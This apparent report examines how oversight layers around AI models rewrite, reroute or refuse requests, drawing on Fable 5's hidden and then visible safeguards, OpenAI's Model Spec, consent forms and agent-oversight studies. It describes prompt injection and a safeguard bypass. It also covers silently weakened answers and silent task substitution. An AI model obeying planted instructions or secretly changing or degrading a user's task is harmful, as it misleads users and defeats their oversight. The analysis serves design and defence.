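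Anthropic also replaced the description in the system card. The changelog in the June 11 version records the new behavior and the removal of a footnote about the earlier safeguards. The card still describes the model-welfare concerns with the first version, so readers can learn that Anthropic had originally modified the model's abilities at run time. Lambert added a note to his post crediting the company with a quick change that addressed a key concern, but he did not think it had fully repaired the loss of trust.

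It would be hard to learn much from comparing users before and after the reversal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone and did not restore access to Fable 5 until July 1. The hidden safeguards had therefore been in use for a few days at most. Nobody has published evidence that they slowed a competitor or made AI development safer, and a few days would probably have been too short to tell.

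### The visible system that replaced them

In Anthropic's apps, a request flagged by Fable 5's classifiers now runs on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that wrote the response. The classifiers still make mistakes, and shortly after launch Understanding AI's reporter found that the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade. The reporter could report this because the switch was visible. The same question soon got a normal response.

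Users can also turn off automatic switching. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged", which is on by default. When it is off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try Fable 5 again or send it unchanged to a less capable model. A researcher comparing models can therefore make sure that Opus never answers in Fable 5's place.

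The setting does not give users control over the classifier. A user who turns switching off still cannot make Fable 5 answer the flagged request as written, so they can use a different model, reword the request or go without an answer. The pause lets the user do the rewording instead of a hidden system. The user knows what they were trying to achieve and can see what the edit gives up.

Anthropic's published test scores, given as percentages, offer a rough idea of how much rerouting reduces performance. Mythos 5 ran without the extra safeguards, while Fable 5 ran with them and could fall back to Opus 4.8. SWE-bench tests repairing real software, and Terminal-Bench tests coding tasks on the command line.

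| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On software repair, Fable 5 scored almost as well as Mythos 5, the model without the extra safeguards. On command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus, and Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes slightly lower scores on some tests to fallback. The loss may have been larger on command-line tasks because they can look more like hacking than ordinary software repair does. These averages include tasks that never triggered a classifier, so the loss on a task that did could be much greater.

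A flag can come late in a job. When Anthropic tested the cybersecurity safeguards on tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Those tasks were supposed to trigger the safeguards, but an agent doing harmless work could also be switched to another model after many steps. If users are notified when the switch happens, they know which parts of the work to check.

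The visible system also became broader under pressure. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and their report led to the export controls. Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to the model, and that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The notice stayed, so developers could at least tell that the extra interruptions came from a safeguard. The episode doesn't show whether the notices helped the Amazon researchers find their method.

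### Who pays for a flagged request

Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 get a refusal by default, along with a category such as "frontier_llm" for frontier AI development. They can choose to have another model answer instead, in which case the response names that model and marks where it took over.

Billing has become stricter since the launch. In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge developers for a refusal that came before any output. By September, it had started charging for them to discourage coordinated attacks, but only in the three categories with the fewest false positives: biology, frontier AI development, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Early refusals for cybersecurity remain free. In every category, if the classifier stops an answer partway through, the user pays for the input and any output already produced.

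If a developer sends a 100,000-token request about a training pipeline and Fable 5 refuses before producing any output, the refusal would cost $1 at the launch price of $10 per million input tokens. If Opus then answers, the developer also pays for that answer, at Opus's lower rate. Anthropic credits part of the cost of processing the conversation a second time, but it doesn't refund the refusal, even if a harmless request triggered the classifier. Under the hidden version, the developer would also have paid for a weakened answer, and would not have known to question the bill.

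Anthropic has since extended the visible approach to other models. Claude Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for frontier AI development and falls back to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says every fallback will come with a notice and a label, and the setting to pause instead of switching works the same way. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked outright rather than passed to another model.

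A notice to a developer doesn't always reach the person using the developer's product. After one fallback, Anthropic's system can send later requests in the same conversation directly to the replacement model for about an hour. This avoids sending Fable 5 requests that it would probably refuse. The later responses still name the model that answered, but they don't contain the marker for a switch, because no model refused during that turn. A product that displays a notice only when the marker appears would tell the user about the first switch, then show several more answers from the weaker model without a label.

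## When users must be told or asked

A rewriting layer can notify users that it changed their request, but the notice can arrive too late to help. Users can also consent to changes through terms they accept in advance, a setting or an approval screen. In general, the layer should get the user's approval before making a change that the user can't reverse. For other changes, it is usually enough to notify the user quickly and provide a way to undo the change. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules are broadly consistent with this approach, but they mainly govern the companies' models, not the oversight layers around them.

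### Four forms of consent

Suppose the shop owner now asks an agent to clear out the old customer records and tell those customers that their accounts are closed. The oversight layer flags both tasks as risky and changes them.

| Owner's instruction | Changed instruction | Can the owner undo the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear out the old customer records | Archive customers with no order since 2022 | Yes, the records are still in the archive |
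| Tell them their accounts are closed | Tell them their accounts are inactive | No, the agent has already sent 1,840 emails |

General terms are the weakest form of consent. When signing up, the owner accepted terms that allowed the service to "modify requests for safety". If the layer relies only on these terms, the agent archives the records and sends the emails without telling the owner about either change. The owner agreed that some changes might happen, but had no chance to refuse these. General terms are enough only for changes that almost nobody would mind, such as hiding a card number from a search tool.

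A standing setting can be much more specific. If the owner has switched on "archive instead of deleting", the layer has permission to make that change, and the owner can withdraw it at any time. The setting doesn't give the layer permission to reword messages to customers. It also gives little real permission if it is on by default and the owner has never seen it. Fable 5's setting for switching models is on by default, but users at least see a notice at each switch.

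If the owner must approve each change, they see the original and the new version before anything runs and can accept, edit or cancel. This is the safest option for the emails, because a customer who had asked the shop to erase their data might reasonably be angry to read that their account was merely inactive.

The last form is to notify the owner afterwards and offer a way to undo the change. The layer archives the records immediately, and the owner sees "1,840 records archived, not deleted", with one button to restore them and another to delete them permanently. This works especially well for the first change, because the owner can still carry out the original instruction later. A notice about the emails would come too late, since the owner could not unsend them.

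The layer can use more than one form for the same request. For example, it could archive the records with a notice and hold the emails for approval. A rewrite from archiving to deleting should need approval unless the owner has already given specific permission.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. OpenAI made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In a statement reproduced in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company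 calls faithfulness "the foundation of this approach" and describes it as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.

OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). It gives the example of an angry email that its sender might later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not act as if the sender had already changed their mind. A designer who relied only on the earlier description could argue that the layer should archive whatever the shop owner asks it to delete, because keeping the business's data is what really matters to the owner.

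Mowshowitz compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), contains three provisions that bear directly on rewriting:

- "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy" requires the model and the user to share an understanding of what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The model needs approval to go further, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest.
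- "Control and communicate side effects" favors actions that are easy to reverse and asks the model to avoid unpleasant surprises.
- "Comply with applicable laws" covers cases where local law requires the model to leave out something that the Spec would otherwise allow. Each affected response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The model must also identify anything it has added.

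The legal provision comes closest to a rule on disclosing rewrites, but it doesn't cover changes a company makes for its own safety reasons.

In October 2026, OpenAI moved the provision on side effects from "root" level to "user" level. Nobody can override a root-level rule by instructing the model, but a user can explicitly override a user-level rule, so users can now waive this protection in advance, much like choosing a standing setting. The change may make little practical difference, because users could already authorize particular side effects.

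These provisions mostly do not bind an oversight layer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product" and mentions monitoring and policy enforcement as separate layers. On that reading, the Spec would not cover ChatGPT's safety router or a component that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. OpenAI also treats the Spec partly as a target and acknowledges that its models do not yet follow it fully.

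For its own consumer products, OpenAI makes a broader promise to be transparent when it significantly adapts model behavior, for example through hidden system messages. Mowshowitz reports that this group of commitments did not change in October. Silently sending a message to another model seems contrary to the spirit of the promise, but the wording concerns how a model behaves, not which model answers. OpenAI encourages outside developers to make the same promise but doesn't require it.

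Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is separate from the constitutions used to train its classifiers, has rules that fit rewriting more closely. Claude should be open about declining and should not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best work. It may suggest a safer task but should not do a different task from the one requested unless the user asks. These rules concern Claude's own conduct. Fable 5's original safeguards acted from outside the model, but they weakened its answers without telling users, which Claude itself is not supposed to do.

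### The case for acting without asking

The main arguments for changing a request without asking the user are that constant questions wear people down, that a notice can help an attacker adjust, and that removing text planted by a third party restores the user's task.

OpenAI makes the first argument in the 2025 Spec, warning that repeated confirmation of trivial actions could lead users to approve everything out of habit. This is usually called approval fatigue. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers rejected only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, which shows how little protection an approval prompt can give. But the experiment doesn't show that fatigue was the cause, since the testers might have approved the dangerous command even if it had come first. An experiment on fatigue would need to vary how many harmless prompts people see before the dangerous one.

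A rough calculation shows why trivial questions are a problem. Let $q$ be the chance that the user would object to a change, $L$ the time they would lose if it went ahead, $a$ the chance that they would notice the problem when asked, and $c$ the time the question takes. Asking is worthwhile if

$$q\,a\,L > c$$

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shop owner would object to the reworded emails, and that dealing with the consequences would take 600 minutes. Even if the owner were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, a one-minute question would save about eight minutes on average. Now suppose the layer hides a card number, with a 0.1 percent chance that the owner would object and 10 minutes needed to deal with the consequences. Asking would save less than a tenth of a second on average. If fifty questions like this one reduced the owner's attentiveness, $a$, to 1 percent, the question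 about the emails would save only 0.6 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes to ask.

For a notice afterwards, the saving is

$$q\,b\,(L-u)$$

where $b$ is the chance that the user reads the notice in time and $u$ is the cost of undoing the change. If the agent has already sent the emails and the owner can do nothing to reduce the loss, $u$ is as large as $L$ and the notice saves nothing.

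These formulas leave out some of what users lose when they don't know about a change. Someone who sees a refusal or a notice can object, correct a misunderstanding or take the request to another service. A silent change removes these options and can also make people worse at using the system, as in the experiment where hidden rewriting removed 58 percent of the benefit of a better image generator.

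### Planted text

Acting without asking is easiest to justify for planted text, such as the note in the customer record, because removing it returns the agent to the owner's task. Agents that browse the web may encounter a lot of suspicious text, and users would quickly tire of being asked about every instance.

There is little reason to worry that the notice would help attackers, because it goes to the owner and not to whoever planted the text. An attacker waiting for stolen data will find out that the attempt failed even without a notice.

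The owner should still get a notice. If the layer only removes the note from what the agent reads, the note stays in the database for the next agent, and the owner never learns that somebody has tampered with the customer records.

The layer may also misjudge which instructions were planted. OpenAI notes that people who ask a coding agent to add a feature normally want it to follow the project's README file, even though its instructions reach the agent through a tool. Under the 2025 Spec, the model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user.

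One of OpenAI's examples shows how to do this without stopping the work. A user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for help drafting a team email about it. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. In the recommended response, the model drafts the email, mentions the suspicious instruction and asks whether the user meant it. The user gets the draft immediately and needs to reply only if the model has misjudged the instruction.

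A rewriting layer could do the same, but its notice should not repeat the planted words where the agent can read them. Repeating them there would put them back into the history the agent uses to plan.

### Harmful requests

When a request is harmful, the person who receives the notice may be the attacker. The argument about probing is strongest here, and it was Anthropic's reason for hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards before it reversed the policy. Approval fatigue matters much less, because most users rarely make such requests. Asking someone who wants instructions for a weapon to approve a safer version would also be pointless, and a service doesn't need consent to refuse.

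When harmful requests are rare, most of the people a classifier flags may have done nothing wrong. A biologist flagged for a harmless question has good reason to object or use another model. The layer can notify users that it has changed or withheld something without revealing which words triggered it. Similarly, under OpenAI's rule on legal omissions, the model gives the type of information omitted and the reason, but not the content.

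A malicious user would still learn that the system had detected the request, as they would from any refusal. But there are defenses against probing besides secrecy, since one of Anthropic's blocking systems held up well in extensive testing. Keeping a classifier's details secret seems reasonable, but hiding from users that their requests have been changed seems much harder to justify.

A layer should also be careful about replacing a harmful request with a harmless one. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. In the recommended response, the assistant declines, then offers information about appealing the claim or contacting the hospital's billing department. A layer could instead rewrite the request as "write an appeal to my insurer". The letter might be useful, but the user didn't ask for it and may not have had a claim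 denied. Offering the alternative takes one extra message but avoids guessing what the user wants.

### Ambiguous requests

Silent rewriting is hardest to defend when a request is merely unclear. Of the three arguments for it, only approval fatigue applies, because there is no attacker who could benefit from a notice and no third-party text to remove. That argument has some merit, since ordinary requests contain many small gaps and nobody wants a question about each one.

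Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. It should make a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions and ask before taking consequential actions. In one example, which closely resembles the shop owner's request, a user asks the model to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended response, the model proposes archiving the emails instead of deleting them and showing the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing, then asks whether that sounds good. The substitution is the same as in the shop example, but here the model tells the user before making it.

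Interpreting a request is different from changing it. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version has the model use context and user history to adjust its work, silently or naturally where possible, without overriding the details of the request. The same distinction would work for an oversight layer. If the owner defined "old" as "no order since 2022" during last year's clear-out, the layer can interpret the word the same way again and only needs to say so in a line of the summary. But if the owner typed "delete permanently", archiving the records would override the instruction, so the layer should ask.

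### Agreeing on a plan before it runs

One way to ask fewer questions is to ask about the whole plan at once. Dhanorkar and colleagues found in interviews that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the work with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. Earlier research had mostly described the last two, so the interviews add evidence of the work developers do in advance.

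The 17 developers interviewed were unusually capable users. Sixteen used agents for work several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder. Interviews can show that developers plan with their agents, but not whether doing so prevents more mistakes than approving each step.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives an example of an agreed plan. A user asks the model to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model lists the dates, the hotel's location, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for finishing the job. It also says it assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. The user can then approve or correct all the bookings in one reply. OpenAI recommends storing the agreement as a structured record, so that software can check the model's actions against it.

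For the shop, such a record could define "old", let the agent archive up to 500 customers, forbid deletion and require a pause before any message to customers. If the query then returned 1,840 customers, the agent would have to check with the owner again.

In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose putting limits and human checkpoints into a specification that the surrounding software enforces, rather than relying on the agent to restrain itself. Such a specification could also bind the oversight layer by listing the changes it may make without asking. This would help with the gap in OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, which are addressed to the model rather than the oversight layer.

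Agents still make many small decisions during a run. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, but participants mostly found its record of the work hard to follow. They wanted help that was easy to ignore, and one expected to react to prominent suggestions with "don't tell me what to do".

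Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat window next to the agent's. It lists decisions the agent has made without asking, but it cannot change the work. Sixteen people prototyped a web application or generated a video, with and without Sidecar. It helped them notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. It also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to the main task. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were the most tiring. Even optional notices therefore take attention, so a layer that reports every trivial edit could make the important ones harder to spot.

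Choosing which decisions to report is difficult for current models. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), a different team from TRIAD's, tested this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* on 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. Eight models read the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision that the user should check. They scored between 0.26 and 0.51 on the main measure, which runs from 0 to 1. A method that organized the evidence improved most of the scores, but none rose above 0.52.

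The same researchers also made 500 changes to how various programs behaved without causing any existing test to fail. One change made a program that had accepted only exact matches also accept answers with a similar meaning. Developers who trusted passing tests, as some did in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, would have missed all of these changes.

Disclosing a rewrite should be much easier than finding an agent's hidden decisions, because the oversight layer has both the original instruction and its replacement. It can show the user what changed without needing another model to work it out.
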